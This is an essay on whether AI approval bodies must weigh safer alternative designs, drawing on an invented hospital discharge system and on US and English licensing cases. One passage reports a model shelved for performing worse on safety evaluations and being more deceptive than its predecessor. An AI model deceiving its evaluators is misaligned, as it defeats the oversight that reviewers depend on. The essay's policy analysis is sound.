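# Must an approval body consider alternative designs before approving an AI deployment?

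## The question and a worked example

Many AI systems need permission before they go into use. An approval body, which may be a regulator, a certifier, a government office or a company's own release board, examines the proposal and allows, refuses or delays it. The applicant, who may be the system's developer or user, normally proposes one design. Another way of building, configuring or restricting the system, or of doing the job without it, might serve the same purpose with less harm. The applicant may have left this alternative out because it costs more or because nobody thought of it. Few AI laws directly specify whether the approval body must consider it. Courts have had to decide the question in older licensing law, including for power stations and roads, and have not always reached the same answer.

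### Who approves AI, and what approval means

The usual model for AI licensing proposals is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may release it. Few AI arrangements combine required testing with power over release. Some governments can demand test results but cannot stop a release, while a privacy regulator may stop a system that it never ordered anyone to test. The power to stop or delay a deployment matters more for the question of alternative designs, because a body without it has little influence over the design.

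Five kinds of body have such a power over AI, or something close to it. Medical device regulators such as the FDA, and in the European Union private certifiers known as notified bodies, decide whether AI software for diagnosis or treatment may go on the market. Data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, can object to a system that processes personal data or forbid it. Government AI offices review systems that ministries and agencies want to use, often on the basis of an impact assessment, a written study of a system's purpose, benefits and harms. Pre-release reviewers test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, before the public gets them. In the United States, a small Commerce Department centre does this work, and it has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre operates within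 a voluntary scheme that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. Companies also run their own release boards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decision.

### A hospital's application

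The following case and its figures are invented. A hospital seeks approval for an AI system that decides when patients can go home and discharges them without a clinician's confirmation. The system makes 40 serious errors per 100,000 cases, where the rule allows 50, and costs $2 a case. The hospital has not proposed a second version of the same software, in which a clinician confirms every discharge. That version makes 15 serious errors per 100,000 cases and costs $5 a case.

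| | Serious errors per 100,000 cases | Cost per case | Cost per 100,000 cases | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's design, no confirmation | 40 | $2 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Version with confirmation | 15 | $5 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Difference | 25 | $3 | $300,000 | |

Confirmation avoids 25 serious errors for an extra $300,000, or $12,000 per error. If a serious error does harm worth *v* dollars on average, the total cost is 200,000 + 40*v* for the applicant's design and 500,000 + 15*v* for the version with confirmation. The two designs break even when *v* is 12,000. Any government valuation of a death is far higher than that, but the harm of an extra night on the ward may be valued at less.

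The version nobody proposed may well be the better choice, but the applicant's design meets the only standard in the rule. The reviewer could approve it, ask the hospital for a comparison first, or refuse until the hospital adds the confirmation step. The table does not determine which of these the reviewer must do.

### Threshold and comparative review

In a threshold review, the reviewer asks only whether the proposed design meets a fixed standard. In a comparative review, the reviewer asks how the design compares with other options, which requires a comparator such as an older product, a human worker or a rival design. OpenAI's process, as written, is a threshold review, since its advisory group judges whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", in the words of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In practice, comparisons are still made. When the company shelved a model in September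 2026, its head of safety pointed out that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

Thresholds also involve implicit comparisons, because somebody has to choose the number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) illustrates this with a skin-diagnosis system subject to the accuracy requirement in the AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI. If the system replaces check-ups by a dermatologist, it has to perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower performance may be enough. The hospital's two versions differ in the same way, since one replaces the clinician and the other assists. A single limit of 50 for both is therefore already questionable, and a rule-maker who had considered the comparison might have set a stricter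 limit for the unattended version.

A review of AI can also be openly comparative. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype scoring scheme for outside assessors, who ask whether a system outperforms the status quo and other alternatives. A development team that considered no simpler, non-AI option scores badly. A top score requires evidence that the system beats both present practice and the non-AI options on all the key dimensions, such as scale and speed. The scheme emphasizes non-AI options, and an assessor who looked no further would miss the hospital's second version, which runs on the same software.

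### Procedural and substantive duties

A duty to consider alternatives may be only procedural, meaning that the reviewer must examine them and give reasons but may still approve the original design. The best-known example is the U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (as amended in 2025), which requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they take major actions that significantly affect the environment, including approving private projects. The statement must cover "a reasonable range of alternatives". In a 2025 opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025), the US Supreme Court called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". A hospital reviewer under such a duty would have to obtain the figures for the confirmed version and set out the comparison, but could still approve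 the unattended design, for instance because the hospital has too few clinicians at night.

Under a substantive duty, the reviewer must refuse or change the proposal if a better alternative meets a stated test. American transport law has imposed such a duty since 1966. The Secretary of Transportation may approve a road through a public park only if there is no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The outcome depends on the wording of the test. If the hospital's regulator had to insist on any workable measure that avoids a serious error for less than $20,000, the applicant's design would fail, but the same design would pass if the figure were $10,000.

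Proposals for AI do not always make clear which of the two duties they would impose. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends that public agencies check for a viable narrow tool before they adopt a general-purpose system. A narrow tool has a bounded task and measurable outputs, it argues, so an agency can realistically establish that it is safe. The duty to check is procedural, and the paper acknowledges that in many cases the agency will find no viable narrow tool. But it also says that agencies should prefer the narrow tool where one exists, and it does not settle whether an agency with good reasons could still choose the general-purpose system.

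### Burden of proof and the option of doing nothing

There is usually little evidence about a design that nobody has proposed. Suppose the figure of 15 errors comes from a trial of 20,000 discharges in which clinicians and software together made three serious errors. That is 15 per 100,000, but the count is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 44, which includes the applicant's 40. The confirmed version may therefore be hardly safer. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the applicant has to show that no workable alternative exists, the approval body will refuse or require more tests. It will approve the deployment if the reviewer or an objector has to show that such an alternative does exist.

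Either side would have difficulty carrying the burden of proof. An outsider may lose for lack of access, because the applicant holds most of the evidence, and Carpenter and Ezell note that AI developers are reluctant to share information about their models and have incentives to limit what they disclose. An applicant would have to prove a negative, which is impossible unless the rule limits the search. A reviewer who resolves every doubt in favour of the alternative may also end up with a worse product. In chemicals policy, where companies have replaced one harmful substance with another that turned out no better, this is called "regrettable substitution".

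The no-action alternative is to withhold approval and leave things as they are. Considering it keeps a reviewer from assuming that refusal does no harm. The US environmental statute expressly requires an agency that considers no action to analyse the negative environmental effects of not going ahead. At the hospital, no action means that clinicians go on discharging patients unaided. If they make 60 serious errors per 100,000 cases, refusal leads to 20 more errors per 100,000 than the applicant's design would. If they make 30, the design meets the limit of 50 but still leaves patients worse off than before. A reviewer who only checked the design against the limit would miss both facts.

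The option of taking no action also matters because many approval bodies can only approve or refuse what is proposed. Such a body cannot order the version with 15 errors. It can refuse the version with 40 and hope that the hospital comes back with the safer one. But if the hospital drops the project instead, and its clinicians make 60 errors on their own, the refusal leaves patients worse off than approval would have.

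### Three questions for any approval regime

An approval body may have a legal duty to consider alternatives to the design in the application. A statute may state this duty expressly, or a court may read it into a general phrase such as "the public interest" or "necessary". If the body has only a power to consider alternatives, it commits no legal error by not asking about them.

The hospital could add the confirmation step, confine the system to low-risk patients, buy a rival's product, hire more discharge nurses or do nothing, and each option departs further from the application than the one before. The American environmental statute counts only alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and that "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". The second condition gives whoever writes the statement of purpose a good deal of control over which alternatives count. The version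 with the confirmation step qualifies if the hospital's purpose is to send patients home safely and sooner, but it is excluded by definition if the purpose is to discharge patients without using clinicians' time.

A reviewer's examination of alternatives can range from a line on a form to an independent trial. The American statute limits an environmental impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, and gives the agency two years to finish it, unless the agency extends the deadline. When the agency decides how full a review a project needs, it does not have to commission new research unless that research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. Timing also matters. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) would have assessors ask at the outset why the AI option is favoured,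 and at the end whether a solution without AI could achieve the same results at lower risk. Asking twice makes sense because nobody has studied the risks at the start, and the applicant has usually spent the money by the end.

### Reasons for and against a duty

The case for a duty starts with the fact that applicants choose which designs to submit. The hospital pays the extra $3 a case, while the patients suffer most of the harm from errors, so the hospital has a reason to leave the confirmed version out of its application. A pass mark does not correct this, because a hospital with 40 errors against a limit of 50 gains nothing at the approval stage by spending more on safety, and could even let the rate rise to 49. Concern for reputation offsets this to some extent. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies have an incentive to do more than barely pass, because they want a good reputation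 with the regulator who will also judge their next product. The same may be true of a large AI developer with a new model every few months, but the incentive is weak for a hospital that applies once.

The first objection to requiring a review of alternatives is delay. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main burden of this type of regulation is the experiments before the decision, and each alternative taken seriously needs its own experiments. Opponents of such duties cite the 88-mile railway in the Supreme Court's 2025 case, which had an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages and was approved in December 2021, but was still not under construction by May 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained of "delay upon delay", though a commentator in Westword objected that he did not give specific support for each of his criticisms. That lawsuit also concerned the effects of oil drilling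 and refining elsewhere, not alternatives. For AI, even weeks matter. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that a White House adviser welcomed the cut from 90 days to at most 30 in a voluntary US testing scheme, because developers could then comply without delaying releases. A second objection is that reviewers would end up designing products, although they have neither the staff to do so nor responsibility when something fails. If the regulator insists on confirmation and tired clinicians click "confirm" without reading, it is unclear who answers for the result. A third objection is that reviews could expose rivals' secrets. To compare the hospital's system with a competitor's, the reviewer needs the competitor's error rates and costs, and may have to reveal some of them in the reasons for the decision. This objection is serious for rival products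 but weak for the confirmed version, because the hospital can produce those figures itself.

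## Storm King and Stonehenge: approvals overturned because an alternative was ignored

In 1965 a US court set aside the licence for a power station on the Hudson River, and in 2021 an English court quashed the consent for a road past Stonehenge. In both cases the approval body had failed to examine an alternative. Both bodies then made the comparison and approved the projects again, but neither project went ahead. The two legal systems start from nearly opposite positions. US courts generally expect an agency to answer a serious alternative that someone puts to it, whereas English courts treat alternatives as irrelevant to an acceptable proposal unless the circumstances are exceptional.

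### The power station at Storm King

Consolidated Edison, which supplied New York City with electricity, applied to the Federal Power Commission in January 1963 for a license to build a plant at Storm King Mountain, according to Marist Archives' *The Scenic Hudson Decision*. The plant would store energy from the company's steam plants in the city. When demand was low, they would power pumps that raised river water to a reservoir behind the mountain, and at peak times the water would run back down through turbines. The city plants would have to generate three kilowatts for every two the new plant delivered. With a capacity of two million kilowatts, it would be the largest plant of its kind in the world, and it was estimated to cost $162 million. Conservation groups and nearby towns objected to the 800-foot powerhouse on the riverfront, some 25 miles of overhead power lines and the danger to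 young fish.

Under the Federal Power Act, the Commission could license only a project "best adapted to a comprehensive plan" for the waterway and its uses, including recreation. The Commission accepted that it therefore had to compare the plant with any available alternative and refuse the licence if the alternative was better, but it disputed how much work the comparison required.

The alternative that decided the case was a set of gas turbines inside the city. Alexander Lurkis, a former chief engineer of the city's Bureau of Gas and Electric, projected Consolidated Edison's peak needs year by year over 15 years and claimed that turbines would meet them and save customers $132 million. The company could also add turbines in small units as demand grew, without running lines across the countryside. A consumer group offered his testimony on 7 January 1965. Six days later the Commission rejected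 it as too late, although it did not issue the licence until 9 March. When the objectors offered the testimony again in April, the Commission dismissed it as "at best" a "disagreement between experts". Hays (1965) pointed out in *Scenic Hudson Preservation v. Fed. Power* that the record held hardly any other expert evidence on turbines. Apart from general statements by company officials, it contained less than ten pages of hastily prepared testimony, from a witness who conceded that he had no firsthand knowledge of the company's system.

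The Commission would probably have lost the case just for refusing to hear Lurkis. But it also argued that objectors who join a proceeding cannot impose an "affirmative burden" on the regulator. Judge Hays, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, answered that the Commission already had that burden. It could not sit as an umpire "blandly calling balls and strikes" between the parties, but had to inquire for itself. The court found several places where it had not. Nobody had established how much power the company could buy from its neighbours. A senior vice-president had testified that such power was available "but not in sufficient quantity", and the Commission never asked how much there was. The company also estimated that underground lines would cost seven to twelve times as much as overhead ones. The Commission's staff doubted the figure because a route along an existing railway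 would be cheaper, but the Commission adopted it because no one had supplied another.

The ruling therefore also shifted the burden of proof. The Commission had accepted the applicant's figures unless an objector could afford to produce better ones, so gaps in the evidence helped the applicant. The court treated such a gap as a reason to set the licence aside.

Hays wrote of a duty "to probe all feasible alternatives", including combinations that no party had worked out, such as some turbines with some purchased power. The Commission could not ignore an alternative on the ground that it lacked the power to order the company to build it. For this, Hays relied on *City of Pittsburgh v. Federal Power Commission*, a 1956 decision in which another appeals court held that a regulator may reject a proposal because a better alternative exists, even if it cannot order that alternative. After a rejection,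 the applicant may still abandon the project rather than build the alternative.

### The second licence and the end of the project

The Commission started again in January 1966. This time it held 100 days of hearings, heard some 60 expert witnesses and compiled a record of more than 19,000 pages. In August 1970 it granted the licence again.

The Commission now had reasons for rejecting gas turbines. After the north-eastern blackout of November 1965, it gave most weight to reserve power that could take over within two minutes of a failure, and turbines needed between three minutes ten seconds and four minutes from a cold start. A staff study found that they would also cost at least $119 million more to operate over 20 years and about $38 million more to build, although Lurkis had promised a saving. The Commission examined nuclear units, a combination of nuclear units and turbines that would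 cost about $159 million more to build, and purchased power, which was assured for only about half the plant's capacity. No objector had offered evidence on other sites for a pumped-storage plant, but the company and the Commission's staff still surveyed the area within 100 miles of the city and studied five sites in detail. This is the clearest sign that the duty to inquire had changed the Commission's behaviour.

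The two-minute requirement decided much of this comparison. It also ruled out the objectors' combination of purchased power and turbines, because a breakdown that cut the city off from its neighbours would cut off the purchased power too. The requirement may well have been sound, but it shows that a reviewer who must consider every alternative can still exclude some by how it defines the need, much as the hospital could by how it states its purpose.

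The appeals court upheld the second licence in October 1971. Hays (1971), in *Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference v. Federal Power Commission*, denied that the first ruling had created a stricter standard of review for environmental cases. Once the Commission had considered the relevant factors, including those it now had to weigh under the National Environmental Policy Act, the court asked only whether "substantial evidence" supported its findings. An agency can meet that test even when the evidence would also support the opposite conclusion. The court also let stand the Commission's reasoning on alternatives, which moved part of the burden of proof back to the objectors. The Commission had held that a more expensive alternative may be in the public interest, but that somebody must show this, and that nobody had done so.

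The vote was two to one, and according to Marist Archives the full court later split four to four on whether to reconsider. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1972. Environmental Law Reporter's *Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference v. Federal Power Commission* (1972) records a dissent by Justice William Douglas, who wanted to examine whether the Commission had correctly weighed the benefits against the environmental harm, a question judges do not decide when enforcing a procedural duty.

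The design did improve. The powerhouse, originally planned to be 80 per cent underground, would now be entirely underground. The Commission removed a visitor centre from the site plans and approved a mile-long riverfront park and a fish hatchery. Overhead lines would leave their existing corridor for only 9.2 miles, on a route that the Commission's staff had worked out and the company had not preferred. For the question of alternative designs, these changes matter at least as much as the turbines. The project remained, but the inquiry produced a less harmful version that the applicant had not initially proposed.

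A separate dispute, over fish, finally stopped the plant. The second licence relied on a study that found no significant harm to the river's striped bass and shad. In 1973 the objectors alleged that the study had ignored the Hudson's tides and so understated the effect on striped bass by as much as ten times. The appeals court ordered new hearings on the fish in May 1974, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Hudson River Fishermen's Ass'n v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1974) reported, and construction, which had begun that March, stopped. The 19,000-page record had therefore contained a possibly serious error on a central point. In 1976 Consolidated Edison still wanted the plant but acknowledged that some alternatives would cost no more. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (1980), signed that December, it agreed to surrender the licence and donate land at the mountain for a public park. In return, the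 company and other utilities avoided a requirement to fit cooling towers at existing plants on the river.

The duty to consider alternatives delayed the project but did not defeat it, since the one full comparison came out in the project's favour. The delay to construction lasted years, and in that time the economics changed and doubts about the fish study emerged. Such a delay is worthwhile if it exposes a mistake, but nobody can know in advance whether it will.

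### The general American duty to answer alternatives

Storm King rested on a statute that gave the Commission what Hays called "a specific planning responsibility". For most agencies, which have no such responsibility, the courts developed a more modest duty from the Administrative Procedure Act. This general statute on how federal agencies act requires courts to set aside arbitrary decisions.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal car-safety regulator had required new cars to have restraints that protect occupants without any action on their part. Manufacturers could fit airbags or automatic seat belts, and most planned to fit belts that the owner could detach. In 1981 the regulator dropped the whole requirement because it concluded that many owners would detach the belts, which made the safety benefit doubtful. The Supreme Court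 held that even if detachable belts were useless, this did not justify dropping the requirement without considering whether to require airbags. The regulator had to address that option and give adequate reasons for rejecting it. The Court added that an agency does not have to consider every policy that somebody can imagine, but airbags were a technology that the existing standard already covered.

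Two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington extended this to options that others put forward. In *City of Brookings v. FCC* (1987), a telephone case, the court described an agency's duty to consider responsible alternatives and explain why it rejects them. *Laclede Gas v. FERC* (1989), a natural gas case, allows an agency to be briefer. When a party raises an alternative that looks reasonable on its face, the agency must either consider it or give some reason for not doing so. A good reason may take only a paragraph.

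The Supreme Court returned to the point in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The Department had ended a programme for people who had come to the United States as children, which shielded many of them from deportation and made them eligible for work permits and other benefits. The legal objection to the programme, as the majority understood it, concerned the benefits, so the Department should have considered keeping the protection from deportation without them. As with the airbags, the option was already part of the policy the agency was abolishing, so the agency could hardly have overlooked it.

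These cases mostly concern general policies, and it is not obvious how far they govern a decision on one applicant's licence. But the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary decisions covers both policies and licensing decisions. The duty to consider alternatives does not depend on formal rulemaking, since *Regents* involved a departmental memorandum, not a regulation adopted after public comment. And in *City of Pittsburgh* and Storm King, courts had required regulators to consider alternatives in individual proceedings well before *State Farm*. An agency that ignored a serious alternative raised during a licence proceeding would therefore be taking a considerable legal risk.

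The obligation to consider alternatives that nobody has raised applies less well to licensing. A rule-maker writes the policy and can choose among its parts, as the car-safety regulator could have kept airbags and dropped belts, whereas a licensing body receives someone else's design. For that body, the nearest equivalent to an option inside the existing policy is a licence condition that it has the power to impose and has imposed before, such as a human check or a restriction on use. A rival's product or a different project doesn't qualify. The licensing statute may also bar the body from comparing the application with such alternatives. Under *State Farm*, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, so a body that must approve any application that meets a fixed standard could lose in court for refusing one because something better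 exists.

### Two rules from broadcasting

US broadcasting law contains both a duty to compare applicants and a ban on doing so. The duty comes from *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945). One company had applied to open a radio station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilocycles, and Ashbacker had applied to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency, where the two would have interfered with each other. The Federal Communications Commission granted the Grand Rapids application without a hearing and scheduled a hearing for Ashbacker's. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because the grant had already decided the outcome of Ashbacker's hearing. When two genuine applications cannot both be granted, the regulator has to hear both before it grants either.

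*Ashbacker* protects a rival applicant's right to a hearing, and the public gets a comparison as a by-product. It does not require an agency to consider a design that nobody has applied for. It also depends on scarcity. If both stations could have broadcast without interference, the Commission could have licensed both without comparing them.

The ban applies when a licence holder wants to sell. Under section 310(d) of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 310(d)), the Commission must decide whether the transfer serves the public interest, but it may not consider whether a different buyer would serve it better. Congress introduced this prohibition in 1952, after the Commission had experimented with a procedure that opened station sales to competing buyers. The prohibition covers only comparisons between buyers, and the Commission may still refuse the sale. Since legislators can exclude a comparison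 in one sentence, it is harder to read the same exclusion into a statute that has no such sentence.

### The English rule and the Stonehenge tunnel

In planning law, English judges developed a starting position close to section 310(d). Landowners may use their land as they like if the use is acceptable in planning terms. The authority therefore asks whether the proposal is acceptable, and it is normally irrelevant that a better one exists. The Court of Appeal restated this rule in *Mount Cook Land v Westminster City Council* (2003). Alternatives become relevant only in exceptional circumstances, typically where a project would do obvious harm and its promoter argues that the public needs it. It then makes sense to ask whether something less harmful would meet the same need. Even then, vague alternatives and those with no real prospect of happening deserve little or no weight.

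The Stonehenge case tested that exception. The A303, a congested main road, runs a short distance south of the stones through a World Heritage Site, protected under a UNESCO convention. In 2018 the national highways company applied for consent to replace about 13 kilometres of it with a dual carriageway. The new road would pass the stones in a 3.3-kilometre tunnel with a one-kilometre open cutting at either end. The western cutting caused most of the opposition. The World Heritage Committee, which oversees the convention, urged the government to consider a longer tunnel that would come out beyond the site's western boundary. The company had estimated that covering part of the western cutting would add £264 million, and that boring a tunnel of about 4.5 kilometres would add £578 million. Local Government Lawyer's *Stonehenge conservation group fails in Court of Appeal bid for judicial review*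 put the price of the scheme at £2.5 billion, so the two options would have raised it by roughly a tenth and a quarter.

Five inspectors examined the application and recommended refusal because they expected permanent and irreversible harm to the site. The Secretary of State for Transport preferred the milder assessment of Historic England, the government's heritage adviser, and gave consent in November 2020. Neither the inspectors nor the minister assessed the relative merits of the longer tunnels. The High Court quashed the consent for that reason in *R (Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited) v Secretary of State* (2021). It also found that officials had not given the minister enough information about the individual monuments, an error that would have been enough by itself to invalidate the consent.

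English public law lets decision-makers choose whether to take many considerations into account. Mr Justice Holgate held that the longer tunnels were not optional in this way, because they were so obviously material that leaving them out was irrational. He stressed that the circumstances were "wholly exceptional". The site had the highest heritage status there is, the minister accepted that the cutting would do some harm, and an international body had specifically asked for the alternative. The options were also already specified, with lengths, positions and prices, so the ruling did not create a duty to investigate like the one in Storm King.

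*Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (Lindblom, Stuart-Smith and Lewis, 2024) describes how the minister then took the decision again. In November 2021 he invited further evidence on alternatives and received more than 1,200 responses, but he did not reopen the public examination. The promoter argued that its scheme was good for the site overall and that the longer tunnels would be only slightly better. The minister thought the scheme did some harm, so he compared the options using his own assessment instead of the promoter's. He gave "great weight" to the harm that a longer tunnel would avoid, but in July 2023 he approved the same scheme again because he did not think the reduction in harm justified the extra cost and delay. He also considered four surface routes and preferred none of them.

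This inquiry was much lighter than the one at Storm King, but it was legally sufficient. Holgate refused permission for a second challenge in February 2024, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the campaigners' appeal in October. By then they were challenging the fairness of the process, the minister's briefing, and his treatment of the convention and of climate policy. The courts could not overturn the central judgment that a longer tunnel was not worth the money. Lindblom and his colleagues said their task was to decide whether the minister had acted lawfully, and they declined to reconsider his view of the merits.

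A new government cancelled the road for budget reasons, announcing in July 2024 that it would not proceed and deciding on 17 March 2026 to revoke the consent. In the official decision letter, *Revocation of the A303 Amesbury to Berwick Down Development Consent Order 2023*, Kopala (2026) cited the lack of funding, changed transport priorities and the uncertainty for landowners, but not the longer tunnel. Some objectors to the revocation put the money already spent at more than £170 million. Once the government could not pay for the cheaper scheme, the case for a more expensive alternative no longer mattered in practice. Traffic still uses the old road past the stones, so both sides were left with the no-action alternative, which neither the inspectors' report nor the 2023 approval had selected as a solution to the traffic.

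### An AI licensing statute that is silent on alternatives

The United States has no general licensing statute for AI, so these rules can only be applied to a hypothetical case. Suppose a legislature creates a licensing body, tells it to approve AI systems when approval is "in the public interest", and does not mention alternatives. The hospital applies for approval of its unattended discharge system and does not mention the safer version, in which a clinician confirms the discharge.

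Under the Storm King approach, the body would have to find the second version itself. Its staff would ask the hospital for error rates with and without confirmation, look at other products and at discharge without AI, and not accept the hospital's cost figures just because nobody had contested them. But a court would probably want more than the words "public interest" before imposing these duties. Hays relied heavily on the Commission's planning role and on a statutory test, "best adapted", whose wording implies a comparison. An AI body would be in a similar position if it had a duty to plan the use of AI across a health system, but not if it only processed applications.

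The *State Farm* line of cases would probably require less. If a nurses' association submitted the trial of the confirmed version, the body would have to respond. It could reject the evidence if it gave a reason, such as that the trial was too small to show that the version is safer. If nobody raised the point, the hospital's opponents would have to argue that confirmation was too obvious to overlook. That argument would be strong if the body had routinely required confirmation in similar licences and weak if it had never done so. All of this assumes the public-interest test. If the statute instead ordered approval of every system that stayed within a fixed error limit, the body probably could not refuse the hospital because of the better version.

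*Ashbacker* would rarely apply, because software licences seldom exclude each other. Two developers can both receive approval for discharge systems, and the body need not rank them. This would change if the law allowed only one system per region, or if approval came with exclusive access to patient records. A legislature that wanted to protect the hospital's choice of supplier would have to enact an express provision like section 310(d). The provision could forbid comparison with rival products but still let the body ask about a safer configuration of the same product.

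An English court would first ask whether the unattended system is acceptable. If it is, the confirmed version is normally irrelevant, even if it would be a cheap improvement. The approval body would have to consider that version only in a situation like Stonehenge, where the body accepts that the system does serious harm, approves it because of a pressing need, and already has a worked-out alternative to consider. A hospital's shortage of beds might count as a pressing need without making the case exceptional enough. The argument for having to consider the alternative would be stronger if the system's failures were irreversible, provided that the safer design had been developed far enough to give the body figures to compare.

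## The Limerick nuclear licence: safer designs the applicant had not proposed

In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the first reactor at the Limerick nuclear power station, 25 miles from Philadelphia, without considering equipment that might have reduced the harm from a meltdown. The agency reasoned that the plant already met the safety standard, but in 1989 a federal appeals court held that this was not enough. Of the older licensing cases, Limerick is the most similar to the case of the hospital whose unattended discharge system stays within its error limit although a safer version exists.

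### The duty to take a hard look

The duty to examine alternatives came from the statute on hydroelectric licences at Storm King, but at Limerick it came from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which binds every federal agency. The NRC's *Written Record of Support of Proposed Amendments to 10 CFR 51.22* explains that how much an agency must write depends on the effect it expects. If the effect may be significant, the agency prepares a full environmental impact statement, which includes the study of alternatives. If the agency thinks a significant effect is unlikely, it may write a shorter environmental assessment to check. For kinds of action that normally have no significant effect, it can adopt a "categorical exclusion" and write neither. An agency that relies on an exclusion does not have to study alternatives, so the choice of category can matter more than the content of the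 analysis.

Courts call the effort the Act requires a "hard look". Becker (1989), writing for the appeals court in Philadelphia in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, explained that an impact statement must discuss the issues and opposing views fully enough for a reasoned decision and clearly enough for outsiders to follow.

The NRC also applies the Atomic Energy Act, which requires a plant to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The dispute at Limerick was about whether a plant that had passed this threshold review still needed the comparison required by NEPA.

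### Equipment for a meltdown

The equipment in question makes a severe accident less harmful but does not prevent one. The NRC calls such options "severe accident mitigation design alternatives". The main candidate at Limerick was a filtered vent. When a reactor core melts, pressure builds up inside the containment, the structure meant to hold the radioactivity in. At a set pressure the vent opens, and a large filter traps the radioactive solids and lets the gases out. People nearby would still receive some radiation, but the filter would hold back the part that kills at once. Another candidate was a device that catches the molten core and channels it to where it cannot break through the containment. Pennsylvania, which supported the challenge, told the court that France, Sweden and West Germany already used filtered vents. The plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, answered that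 the technology needed more study.

For most of the 1970s the regulator left severe accidents out of its environmental reviews because it thought them too unlikely. A 1975 study put the risk higher than expected, and in March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania. In 1980 the NRC told its staff to consider severe accidents in future environmental reviews, and it started research on equipment to mitigate them. Limerick's impact statement examined the risk of a severe accident at length but neither considered nor rejected any device for reducing the harm. In 1985 the NRC concluded in a policy statement that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and that individual licensing cases were the wrong place to discuss such equipment.

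Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, asked the NRC to consider the equipment. A licensing board refused because the group had not identified a "particular, cost-effective design alternative for a particular accident sequence". Few citizens' groups could meet that demand, since they would have to do the engineering before the board would consider the issue. The NRC's appeal board disagreed on this point. The group was relying on NRC-sponsored studies, which included preliminary conclusions about Limerick itself. One of the studies, from 1983, covered Limerick and two other plants near large cities and found that "a serious look at what measures are best is still needed".

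The objectors at Storm King had needed their own expert to work out the gas turbine alternative, but at Limerick the regulator had supplied the alternatives and the group only had to point to them. The appeal board still kept the issue out of the case, this time because of the 1985 policy statement.

### Why meeting the safety standard was not enough

The NRC argued that a plant which satisfied the Atomic Energy Act needed no further comparison under NEPA. Becker rejected this because NEPA requires agencies to comply "to the fullest extent possible". The legislators who settled that phrase had explained that an agency was excused only if another law expressly prohibited compliance or compliance was truly impossible, and the NRC claimed neither. The NRC's own environmental regulations also required it to consider alternatives, and it had said in 1984 that these included alternative plant designs.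 A plant that meets its safety standard still poses some risk, and the purpose of the comparison is to find out whether a reasonable change would reduce it.

The NRC could not rely on its 1985 policy statement either. An agency can settle a question for all future cases by making a rule, but it must gather evidence, invite comments and defend the rule in court. A policy statement only announces how the agency intends to act, and the agency must justify the policy each time it applies it. The NRC had treated the statement as final during the licensing case, but it told the court that the statement had never been binding and that the objectors should therefore have challenged it. Becker replied that the agency could not "have it both ways". In any case, the statement's content could not have justified the exclusion, because it included no findings on the cost or effectiveness of any particular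 device.

A proper rule might have failed too, because the answer differed from plant to plant. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983) the Supreme Court had let the NRC assume, in all licensing cases, that permanently stored nuclear waste would not leak. That made sense because waste from every plant was supposed to go to a common repository. But the value of a filtered vent depends on the plant and on how many people live near it. Risk is the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its consequences, so two identical reactors carry different risks if only one is near a city. The impact statement projected that about seven million people would live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000.

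Finally, the NRC's lawyers argued that severe accidents were too "remote and speculative" to need study, a recognised exception under NEPA. But the agency had not given this reason when it decided the case, and courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time. The claim was also hard to reconcile with the $50 million the agency had spent studying such accidents. One of its commissioners, James Asselstine, had cited an NRC estimate of a 50-50 chance of another accident at least as severe as Three Mile Island within 20 years.

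The NRC had to go back and consider the equipment, but the licence remained in force and the reactor could keep running, because the group had asked for a hearing on the issue and not for the court to suspend the licence. This weakens the complaint that a duty to consider alternatives always causes delay. Letting the reactor run also made the victory less valuable, because a vent is harder to add to a finished reactor than to include in the plans.

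The group lost on another issue, whether the NRC had to assess the risk of sabotage. The agency answered that no existing method could estimate that risk meaningfully, and the majority held that the group had not rebutted this. Judge Anthony Scirica dissented. He argued that a risk that is hard to measure may still be significant, and that an agency that says it cannot study a risk should have to prove that it cannot. The burden of proof depended heavily on the agency's reason. The agency had given no reason that concerned the filtered vent itself, so the group did not have to prove that the vent was worthwhile. But it had given a specific technical reason for not assessing sabotage, and the group had to overcome it.

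### Pricing a safer design

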